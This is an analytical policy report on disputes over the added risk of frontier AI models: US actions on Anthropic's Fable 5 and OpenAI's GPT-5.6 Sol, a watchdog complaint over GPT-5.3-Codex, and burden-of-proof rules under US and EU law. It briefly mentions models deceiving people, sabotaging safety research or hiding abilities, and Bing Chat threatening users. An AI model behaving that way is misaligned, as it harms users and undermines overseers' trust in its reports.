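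Neither side gave up its position on the added risk. On June 30, Anthropic still held that the bypass had involved only routine defensive work, while Lutnick described the outcome as a government approval. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce". Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls in the George W. Bush administration, welcomed the decision but wrote on LinkedIn that the affair illustrated the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

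No neutral body ruled on how much danger Fable 5 had added. Anthropic ran the replication tests and chose the outside expert, and CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), sent on June 18, four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, asked Lutnick whether the capability of concern was unique to one model, whether unrestricted models had it too, and whether the department had evaluated all of them against the same standard. A month later Kessler told the House committee only that the government makes its own independent assessments. The one finding attributed to CAISI, that the safeguards were strong, concerns how hard Fable 5 is to misuse, not how much more a successful attacker would gain from it than from the other models on sale.

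## What happened in other disputes over the same evidence?

Other disputes over added risk have ended without an order like the one against Fable 5. In 2024 the US government considered restricting open-weight models and decided not to. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework, and therefore California law, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. In June 2026 OpenAI delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 Sol at officials' request. In each case the two sides relied on largely the same facts, but they compared the models with different things or disagreed about what to do while the evidence was unclear.

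### Open-weight models in 2024

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to report on open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the branch of the department that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, handled the report. It invited public comments in February 2024, received 332, and published the report in July.

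In NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a risk counts as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

1. Open models pose more of it than closed models do.
2. Large general-purpose models pose more of it than smaller AI models and non-AI technology, such as search engines.
3. Future open models would add to the risk from those that people can already download.

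The third condition reflects what a government can still affect, since no rule can take back weights people already have. NTIA used the test to avoid treating open models more strictly than other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. It did not conclude that releasing an unsafe model is wise whenever equally unsafe ones exist. A danger that open and closed models share equally is not marginal under this test, but it may still justify rules that cover both.

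Meta (2024), which had released Llama 2 with open weights, urged NTIA to compare open models with closed ones and with older technology. Its example was phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into giving up passwords or installing malicious software. Meta argued that criminals didn't need a language model to write these messages, which did harm only when somebody acted on them. It concluded that better log-in systems would help more than limits on access to models. Meta also thought closed models were less safe than they looked, because weights can leak and safeguards can fail.

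NTIA accepted much of Meta's method but not its phishing example. It thought phishing and similar deception might be the most significant near-term help open weights gave attackers. Meta had asked whether phishing was possible without language models, and it clearly was. NTIA was also concerned with scale, since a large number of attacks could overwhelm the police even if each one used a familiar method.

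The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that works on the dangers of very advanced AI, started from the opposite presumption. MIRI (2024) held that developers should release weights only if one can be confident that no significant harm will follow. It acknowledged that openness helped researchers and thought the models of the time probably did not threaten catastrophe. It therefore disagreed with Meta less about those models than about the rule for later ones. Release is irreversible, and users keep finding new ways to improve a model through better prompts, supporting software or further training, so a test that finds nothing dangerous can't establish what people will later do with the same weights.

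OpenAI (2024) took a position between the two. It wanted developers of the most expensive models, those costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more, to assess catastrophic risk before any release, open or closed. Before an open release, it also wanted them to test versions that a malicious user could feasibly make by training the model further. It would have exempted cheaper models, which it considered much less likely to be dangerous. OpenAI had some direct evidence that closed access helped against misuse. Working with Microsoft, it had found state-linked hackers using its models and disrupted their operations. It could not have done this if the hackers had been running the models on their own machines.

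OpenAI also told NTIA that it had concluded from its study of GPT-4 and biological threats that the model "poses no significant marginal risk". Two months earlier, the company had made a weaker claim in its report on the study, writing that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift".

NTIA found little evidence that the models of 2024 added danger. It wrote that no model at the time, open or closed, helped with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons more than information on the internet did. It found the added risk of hacking uncertain. It also recognised a weakness in its approach. Researchers mostly study models that are already out, so the evidence for restricting a model might arrive too late to prevent its release.

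Closed models offer a partial way around this problem because they usually gain new abilities first. NTIA recommended tracking the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and open models catching up. MIRI's rough estimate was two years, based on Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from December 2023 that seemed about as capable as the closed GPT-3.5 from March 2022.

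NTIA concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended leaving open models unrestricted in the meantime. It wrote that limits on access "should require significant evidence of risk", which put the burden of proof on whoever wanted them. It reasoned that a ban would slow research, including the research needed to measure the risk, and that other countries could release similar models anyway.

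NTIA combined its advice to wait and watch with a plan for monitoring. For weapons, officials might track how much scientific training a person would need to build one with a model's help and how hard the materials were to buy. They would decide beforehand which findings should trigger a response. But NTIA acknowledged that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks, so its advice depended on a system that nobody had built.

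Federal policy has since continued to favour open weights, though not because of new measurements of marginal risk. On its first day in office, the Trump administration rescinded a Biden-era requirement to submit safety tests, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for federal support for open models. The executive order of June 2, 2026 bars mandatory federal licensing of new models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The administration intervened that month, against Anthropic and then with OpenAI, but over closed models that their developers could still withhold.

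### The staged release of GPT-5.6 Sol

On June 24, 2026, twelve days after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted the company's next model to go first to a short list of trusted partners. He said officials would be "approving access customer by customer". *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to conversations with two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy. On June 26 OpenAI announced that it would release the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to a restricted group, which numbered roughly 20 customers according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

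OpenAI argued mainly from the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the most demanding test, in which Sol spent days looking for flaws in widely used and well-defended software, including web browsers. Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, such as ways to read or alter a program's memory, but it never assembled a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore rated it High rather than Critical for cybersecurity. A Critical model could, for instance, develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

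A model can stay well below that level and still add a great deal. In the same test, Sol gained some control over a program through a memory flaw that GPT-5.5 could only use to crash it. OpenAI gave both models the same rating it had given GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, so the rating couldn't show how much any of these models added over the one before.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) also called the model competitive with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting known flaws, while producing only about a third as much output. This comparison could help either side. Matching an existing model suggests that little is new, but only a limited set of organisations could use Mythos, so most attackers did not have it as an alternative. In the dispute over Fable 5, an official had also said that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration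 before release, which made OpenAI's claim a reason to review Sol.

The order against Anthropic had changed the baseline. Fable 5 was still offline on June 26, so Sol would have entered a market without one of its closest rivals. By July 9, Fable 5 had been back for eight days. Releasing the same model could therefore have added less to what the public could already use in July than in June. Officials did not give this as a reason for the delay.

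It is unclear what officials did compare Sol with, because they published no assessment of their own. According to press accounts, they were concerned about hacking, and more so after Anthropic announced Mythos. Quartz (2026) adds that Sol's abilities in coding and biology also drew scrutiny. Outside testing did find an increase in biology. SecureBio, which tested early versions for OpenAI with the content filters off, recorded 68.3% on one expert-level benchmark, compared with 59.7% for GPT-5.5. It concluded that GPT-5.6 could substantially help some people, including laboratory scientists with little computing experience, though the model's judgement had important limitations. These results measure capability and provide little evidence about how much dangerous help would get past the filters.

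OpenAI partly accepted the case for caution. It acknowledged that its thresholds could not cover every way of using the model or combining it with other tools, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for stronger safeguards and a phased release. But it objected to the government's part in choosing customers, writing that such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and people who defend computer systems. OpenAI said it had agreed to it because this looked like the strongest path to a wider release within weeks, and that it was working with the administration on a repeatable process for later models.

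Accounts differ on how voluntary the arrangement was. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model. According to Roytburg and Nolan, OpenAI described a process in which it shared customers' names and the government gave feedback. But Altman had referred to approval in his message to staff, and Techopedia reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned him to warn against a public release without prior approval. The same department had also just forced a rival's models offline, so OpenAI had reason to think that refusing could bring an order. Whatever the legal position, the doubt kept the model from the public while the government tested it.

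CAISI carried out the tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light, though the White House official disputed that description. General release followed on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quotes Altman crediting a "collaborative back and forth" with officials for "many changes", but neither Axios nor Quartz identifies them. It is therefore unclear whether the government's testers found a serious fault, or whether the delay reduced the risk by more than the two extra weeks of safety testing that OpenAI had planned anyway would have.

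The lack of an explanation also troubled people outside the company. AsiaOne quotes Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan complaining that officials were deciding who got access with "No law. No process. No oversight." A published comparison would have let outsiders judge whether Sol and Fable 5 had faced the same test.

OpenAI was willing to hold back a model under its own rules. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) notes that in August the company delayed its next model, Astra, after preliminary tests raised the possibility that it had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had written and published that threshold itself, whereas with Sol it had waited on officials who had published no criteria.

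### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of a safety framework

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex began with an allegation by the Midas Project, a private group that monitors AI companies but has no power to enforce the law. The allegation mattered because California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

OpenAI released the coding model on February 5, 2026. As a precaution, it treated the model as High for cybersecurity, which it had not done with any earlier model, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold. This activated safeguards against misuse by hackers. The Midas Project argued that the framework also required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It said OpenAI did not appear to have put these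 in place.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the extra safeguards were necessary only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said the safety report released with the model had clarified it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before the release.

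Most of this dispute is about wording, which no measurement of the model could settle. But even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to establish whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said that the model had shown none on proxy tests, which measure related abilities, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed. It also said it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the new model lacked the ability, and noted that the company's previous, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

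OpenAI thus handled two gaps in the evidence in opposite ways. It applied the safeguards against hackers although it could not show that the model had High cyber ability, but it left out the safeguards that long-range autonomy would have required although it could not conclusively show that the model lacked such autonomy. Each choice may be defensible, since the proxy tests were some evidence and the two kinds of safeguard have different drawbacks. But a framework that doesn't specify which way to resolve doubt lets the company choose each time. The previous model's record also could not settle the matter for the Midas Project, because leading a benchmark shows that a model is better than its rivals, and OpenAI's condition concerned a level of ability.

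OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As of February 10, no official had publicly said which reading was right. In the meantime, the uncertainty favoured OpenAI because its accuser could not compel it to hand over evidence or change anything.

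Government testers may also be unable to check a developer's claims. Before the release of GPT-5.5, OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards, and that its own campaign with outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for hacking. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AISI could not run the tests it needed to verify this. The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's word, although the lack of a check is not evidence that the fix failed. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 without that verification, whereas Sol, which had the same cybersecurity rating, was not generally released until the government had finished testing.

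| | Open weights, 2024 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Research on released models and public comments | Tests by OpenAI, outside evaluators and CAISI | OpenAI's proxy tests and expert judgement |
| Comparison | Closed models, older technology and weights already released | OpenAI: its Critical threshold, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. Officials: not published | OpenAI: the conditions in its framework. Midas Project: the same framework and the previous model |
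| Doubt counted against | Restriction | General release | The accuser |
| Outcome | No restrictions, with monitoring recommended | General release after 13 days | No public official finding as of February 10 |

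## Who should have to prove the case, and how firmly?

When the evidence about a model is inconclusive, the outcome depends on which side has to prove its case. In 2024 NTIA left open-weight models unrestricted because nobody had shown that they added enough danger to justify restrictions. In 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol stayed off general release until the government had tested it, although there was no published evidence that it added too much danger.

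Lawyers distinguish three things that people in these disputes often confuse. The burden of production is the duty to present evidence. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if that evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof sets how convincing the evidence must be. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) describes the burden of proof as a tool that most legal systems use to manage uncertainty. Usually each party must prove its own claims, with exceptions that protect weaker parties such as consumers. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while many civil courts require only that a claim be more likely true than not.

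The burden of production, the burden of persuasion and the standard of proof can favour different sides under the same law. Suppose a law requires a developer to hand over all its test results and requires an agency to persuade a judge that the model adds serious risk. The developer then has the burden of production and the agency has the burden of persuasion. If the agency has to show only a 5% chance of serious added risk, its task is easy. If it has to show a 90% chance, the developer hands over the same documents and nearly always wins.

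Moving the burden of persuasion can make little difference if the standard moves too. An agency that must show at least a 5% chance of serious risk wins the same cases as it would if the developer had to show a more than 95% chance of no serious risk. The burden matters when nobody has any evidence, for example because nobody has tested the model for a new kind of attack. Whoever has the burden then loses, and so has a reason to pay for the tests. A rebuttable presumption, such as the EU's for models trained with very large amounts of computing power, works this way.

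### A cut-off for acting under doubt

A simple calculation can help to choose the standard. Restricting a model has a cost, C, whether or not the model is dangerous. Releasing it leads to a loss, L, only if the model does add serious risk, and L counts only the loss that a restriction would have prevented. If the probability of serious risk is p, the expected loss from release is p × L. The rule is then:

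**restrict if p > C ÷ L**

Suppose restricting a model costs $2 billion and the harm it might cause would cost $100 billion. The cut-off is then 2%. If officials put the probability of harm at 5%, release has an expected loss of $5 billion, which exceeds the $2 billion cost of restriction, so under the rule they should restrict the model. Under a "more likely than not" standard, they should allow its release, because 5% is far below 50%.

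Releasing 1,000 such models would cause a total loss of 5,000, and restricting them all would cause a loss of 2,000. But 950 of the restricted models would have added no serious risk, and their developers could reasonably complain. The "more likely than not" standard suits disputes in which a mistake in either direction is about equally bad. Here a needless restriction causes a loss of 2, while a mistaken release causes a loss 98 greater than restriction would have. A 50% cut-off would be right only if the loss from restricting a model were half the loss it prevents.

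L accounts for what attackers could do with other models. If they would switch to a rival's model and cause 90 of the 100 anyway, restriction prevents only 10. The cut-off then rises to 20%, so an estimate of 5% favours release.

The example also leaves out the benefits to people who protect computer systems, which would be lost if the model were restricted. If they would have used the model to prevent losses of 6, restricting it costs 8 instead of 2. The cut-off rises to 8%, and the same estimate again favours release.

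The rule can't settle a dispute about the probability. A developer that estimates 1% and an agency that estimates 10% are on opposite sides of the original cut-off. Averaging the two gives 5.5%, but rewards whichever side exaggerates more. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* calls estimates of AI risk highly unreliable and warns that fixed limits could encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. It recommends using such limits to inform decisions, but not as the sole basis for them. Very large losses make the problem worse. If L were 100,000, the cut-off would be 0.002%, and no existing test could show that the risk was that small.

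### Can anyone undo the decision?

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer controls, so the developer can withdraw it. If monitoring would let the developer do this after a tenth of the damage, restricting the model at the outset prevents a loss of only about 10, and the cut-off rises from 2% to nearly 20%. For an open-weight model, the whole loss of 100 remains at stake. The same 5% estimate can therefore support releasing a model as a hosted service and withholding its weights. Hosting is only a partial remedy, though, because switching a model off doesn't undo the help it has already given, and a thief who copies the weights can keep using them.

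A temporary hold differs from a ban in a similar way. Suppose a hold causes a loss of 0.2 and gives testers time to establish whether the model adds serious risk. Officials then restrict the model only if it does. The table shows the expected loss from each choice.

| Estimated chance of serious risk | Release now | Ban | Hold, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 2 | 0.22 |
| 5% | 5 | 2 | 0.30 |
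| 10% | 10 | 2 | 0.40 |

Given these losses, the hold is the best choice for any risk estimate between about 0.2% and 90%. The developer that estimates 1% and the agency that estimates 10% can therefore both accept the hold without agreeing on whose estimate is right.

All this depends on the tests being conclusive. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that the results of an extensive laboratory trial on biological risk remained ambiguous. A hold that ends without a conclusive result causes a loss of 0.2 without settling the dispute, and ten such holds in a row cause as much loss as the ban.

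### The case for putting the burden on developers

A developer knows how it trained a model, what its unpublished tests showed and how often its filters fail. An agency can learn these things only slowly, or only if the developer cooperates. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies to AI an argument from Judge Weeramantry's dissent at the International Court of Justice, when New Zealand tried to reopen its case about nuclear testing. The judge thought it logical to place the burden of proof on the party threatening the damage when that damage may be irreversible and that party holds most of the information. The paper also says that AI developers should fully understand the threat from their products before they sell them. Developers often don't, but they usually understand it better than an agency does.

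The burden of proof also affects how much evidence exists, because a developer that wins when evidence is missing has little reason to look for it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites common legal advice that warns companies against writing down dangers, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. It also gives the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that threatened some users in February 2023. Microsoft patched the problems but never published a report on the incident.

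Waiting for harm to appear is especially risky when the harm is rare and severe. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger made nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986. At the usual 95% confidence level, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

Other hazardous industries already require the people who build or run a system to make a safety case for it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until its builder or operator convinces them otherwise.

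Buhl and colleagues sketch what a safety case might contain for a widely available AI model. The developer specifies who can use the model, which safeguards are in place and how much later improvement the argument allows for. It sets an objective, such as keeping the yearly chance that the model causes an event killing 1,000 or more people below one in 10 million. It then argues that the model meets the objective, perhaps because it lacks the necessary abilities, and supports each claim with test results and expert reports. If the model improves beyond the allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

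Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Buhl and colleagues trace their wider adoption to accidents between the 1960s and 1980s. Critics argued after these accidents that fixed design rules did not make companies think comprehensively about safety. By 2024, six British industries used safety cases (*Safety Cases*, 2024).

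When the developer has the burden of proof, a regulator sets the standard and the developer shows that it has met it. American reactor designs, for example, must show that serious damage to the core is expected less than once in 10,000 years. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same approach for AI, with an illustrative limit of one in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons. But *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) found that no major jurisdiction had set an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI, and argued that neither engineers nor companies certifying themselves should choose it. Until someone sets that rate, developers can't know what standard they have to meet.

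The comparison with reactors also has limits. Ziosi and colleagues note that engineers designed safety cases for mature technical systems, and that when risks are numerous, ill-defined or hard to model, safety cases become less useful and could create a false sense of safety. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety assurance, think AI researchers have borrowed the method incompletely. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of the safety argument, whereas proposals for AI concentrate on tests at release. Feakins and colleagues warn that this could lead to "paper safety", in which the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made.

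### The case for putting the burden on the authority

A developer can show that its model passed particular tests, but it can't prove that nobody will ever find a way to misuse it. To be 95% confident that a safeguard fails on fewer than one in 10,000 dangerous requests, testers must see it block about 30,000 randomly chosen ones in a row. Even that wouldn't rule out a successful attack, because attackers don't choose their requests at random.

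Developers find it increasingly hard to give such assurances about their own models. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds, but said that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low. The tests were not enough to argue strongly that the risk was high, either. On that evidence, a developer would lose if it had to show low risk, and so would an agency that had to show high risk.

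Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) acknowledges that "no classifier is perfect", so a requirement for perfect safeguards would amount to a ban on capable models. Whoever has the burden of proof, the standard needs to specify how much safeguard failure is tolerable.

Proving safety also takes time and money. During the delay, defenders go without a tool that might help them, as they did while Fable 5 was offline. Small companies suffer more than large ones, since few start-ups could afford a 527-participant trial like Amazon's. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) warns that making providers demonstrate compliance may raise the cost of entering the market and strengthen the largest companies.

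An official who can demand proof of safety without defining it can reject any evidence, and can use that power to favour one company or punish another. Anthropic complained that the letter about Fable 5 gave no specifics, which left the company guessing what would satisfy the government. Requiring the authority to state and support its reasons would limit this abuse, and so would a published standard, even if the developer had the burden of proof. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that under US aviation rules, for example, failures that prevent safe flight should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours.

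### The debate over evidence-based policy

Much of this debate uses the term "evidence-based AI policy". Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* in response to the dispute over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most advanced models. They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard", because major legislation that misunderstands a risk can do more harm than good. They also called for more research on marginal risk.

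Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, went further and argued that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand the marginal risks of AI.

Casper and colleagues replied that the available evidence is biased, because companies disclose selectively and researchers neglect harms that are hard to measure. They noted that tobacco and fossil fuel interests had used calls for more research to delay regulation. They also criticised *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* for not disclosing that five of its 17 authors had ties to for-profit companies. A note added in October 2024 said that several authors had unlisted affiliations. These are reasons to look closely at a demand for more evidence, but they don't show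 that the demand is wrong.

Casper and colleagues' better argument distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition facts on the label is process regulation. The researchers accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In legal terms, they would give developers a burden of production immediately, regardless of who later has the burden of persuasion.

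Casper and colleagues expect two objections to process rules. The first is that the rules require too much work. They answer that large developers have already promised to do some of the most demanding parts. The second is that process rules will lead to stricter ones. They reply that this would happen only if the new evidence persuaded policymakers.

The two camps agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted more transparency, monitoring after release and possibly a registry of capable models. They proposed a "blueprint" pairing possible conditions, such as a model gaining a specific ability, with suitable responses. People who disagreed about whether a condition would arise could still agree on what to do if it did. Casper and colleagues found the proposal agreeable but too vague for anyone to know when it had been carried out. In a 2025 interview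 with Stanford HAI, Bommasani argued that policymakers could also help scientists reach consensus, including about what remains uncertain.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and comparisons with past cases as evidence, along with observed harm. If only observed harm counted, an authority with the burden of proof could not act until harm had occurred.

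Neither position easily settles a case like Fable 5. An order to withdraw a model is substantive, so by Casper and colleagues' reasoning, thin evidence is a legitimate argument against it. But a 19-day suspension commits a government to much less than a permanent ban or a new statute, so the high standard Bommasani and colleagues ask for may not fully apply.

### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

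Anthropic's policy in May 2025 put the burden of proof on the company. It required stronger safeguards for any model that had reached a capability threshold or that Anthropic had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below one. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the relevant tests, including an uplift trial whose result was close to the company's limit. Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for the stronger safeguards, so it applied them while it continued its tests.

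The new measures included rewards for people who reported jailbreaks and filters that monitored conversations in real time, at first only for biological weapons. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights from theft.

The decision rule helps explain why Anthropic could be this cautious. Even a small chance of serious risk justifies a precaution that has minor drawbacks and is easy to reverse. Customers still got the model, and the company expected only a moderate increase in computing costs and some wrongly blocked requests. It could also remove the protections if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

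The same doubt would have mattered far more if the policy had required Anthropic to withhold the model. A company that places the burden of proof on itself also judges whether it has met that burden. GovAI reports that Anthropic later argued its old policy had given it a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds, because doing so would have triggered very expensive measures or even a pause.

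In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that its uncertainty had been enough to justify safeguards on its own models, but made a weak case for action across the industry. It kept the safeguards it had introduced with Opus 4 but dropped an earlier commitment to produce an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from models able to automate AI research. According to GovAI, Anthropic's policy now calls for a "strong argument" at that threshold only as an industry-wide recommendation.

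## What do current laws say about the comparison and about challenging a decision?

In June 2026, Anthropic offered evidence that a model only matches its rivals. The legal effect of such evidence varies by jurisdiction. In the EU, it would tend to confirm that a model belongs in the most heavily regulated class. In California, it would not bring dangerous information under the law's exception for publicly accessible material. The military-intelligence rule that the US government cited against Anthropic doesn't mention rival products.

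| Law | What officials compare the model with | Who has to prove what | How a developer can contest the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The most advanced models | Above a computing threshold, the developer must show there is no systemic risk | Arguments to the European Commission, then the EU courts |
| California's SB 53 | For information, public sources other than AI models | The state must prove a violation | Defence in a civil case |
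| US executive order of June 2026 | A classified benchmark of hacking ability | The order sets no public standard of proof | Taking part is voluntary |
| US export-control letter | Nothing: the risk must be "unacceptable" | Officials decide, and need not publish evidence | Appeal within the Commerce Department, then narrow claims in court |

### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of serious, large-scale harm from the most capable models. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 51*, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). By a common rule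 of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore need about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations and exceed the threshold.

This calculation involves no other model, but a developer's attempt to rebut the presumption can bring in a comparison. The law firm DLA Piper, summarising guidelines that the Commission adopted in July 2025, says the developer must use the model's capabilities to show that the model presents no systemic risk. The Commission has broad leeway to judge whether those capabilities match or exceed those of "the most advanced models", a standard it expects to change over time.

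The EU's baseline therefore moves, like the moving baselines in company policies, but with the opposite effect. Suppose the leading model scores 80 on a relevant set of tests, a second developer's model scores 78 and a third's scores 50. Under a company policy with a moving baseline, the second developer could argue that its model adds almost no risk to what the leading model already poses. Under the AI Act, the same scores place its model among the most advanced, and the third developer has the better chance of rebutting the presumption. If the leading models reach 150 in two years, the second developer may have a good argument too.

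According to DLA Piper, a developer also can't rebut the presumption by showing that it has mitigated the risk, although the mitigations can count later, when it has to manage that risk. Under this approach, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would belong in the same class because they are one underlying model with different protections. DLA Piper adds that it can be hard to show that a model has not developed unexpected abilities and will not develop them later.

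The procedure is in the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, which includes amendments up to July 27, 2026:

1. The provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the market, notifies the Commission within two weeks of meeting the computing threshold or learning that the model will meet it.
2. With this notification the provider may submit arguments that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk.
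3. If the arguments are not "sufficiently substantiated" and the provider has not demonstrated its case, the Commission must reject them. The model then counts as one with systemic risk.

The provider therefore has both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion, and little time to meet them. Companies usually plan their computing budgets before training starts, so the two weeks could run out before there is a finished model to test. Even with a finished model, two weeks is too short for a serious uplift trial, since the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial needed eight weeks.

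The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It must apply criteria in an annex to the Act, including the model's size, its benchmark results and its number of users. The developer can ask for a reassessment six months after the decision, and again six months after each refusal. It needs "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision, so arguing that the Commission misread the original evidence is not enough. A rival's later release might count as a new reason if it showed that the designated model had fallen well behind. As worded, this route covers only models that the Commission has designated, not those whose providers tried and failed to rebut the presumption.

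The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current. The Act doesn't require the Commission to publish the providers' arguments or its reasons for rejecting them, so a successful rebuttal may not become a public precedent that other developers can use.

### Comparisons allowed by the EU's code of practice

Once a model is in the systemic-risk class, its provider must assess and reduce the risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes one way to do this and permits two kinds of comparison.

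The first concerns theft. A model is exempt from the code's security commitment if it is less capable than at least one open-weight model. Someone who stole it would gain less than they could already get for free. The exemption doesn't require the open-weight model to be safe. The developer has to show that its own model is inferior across the relevant capabilities, so a closed model that matches the best open one still needs protection.

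The second comparison allows a developer to do less evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model is generally one that has already been through the code's full assessment and whose risks that model's developer found acceptable. The developer making the comparison must also know enough about the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards. It will know this about its own earlier models and perhaps about open-weight ones, but rarely about a competitor's closed model.

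The reference model therefore has to be acceptably safe before a developer can rely on it, whereas OpenAI's 2025 clause on rivals applied when the other model was poorly protected. Williams and colleagues found the code unclear on comparisons for safeguards other than security, so a developer that copies a less careful rival can't count on the Commission to agree.

### The Commission's powers and the EU courts

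The scientific panel can start a case with fairly little evidence. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 90*, it may send an alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The panel must describe the facts and give its reasons. At least a simple majority of its members should support an alert, according to the implementing rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

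An alert doesn't bind the European Commission, which can respond by asking the developer for documents or by having the AI Office, its department for this work, evaluate the model. *Article 92* lets the Commission appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including source code. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and the fines for refusing. These powers help with a problem in earlier disputes, where outsiders could not check a developer's claims.

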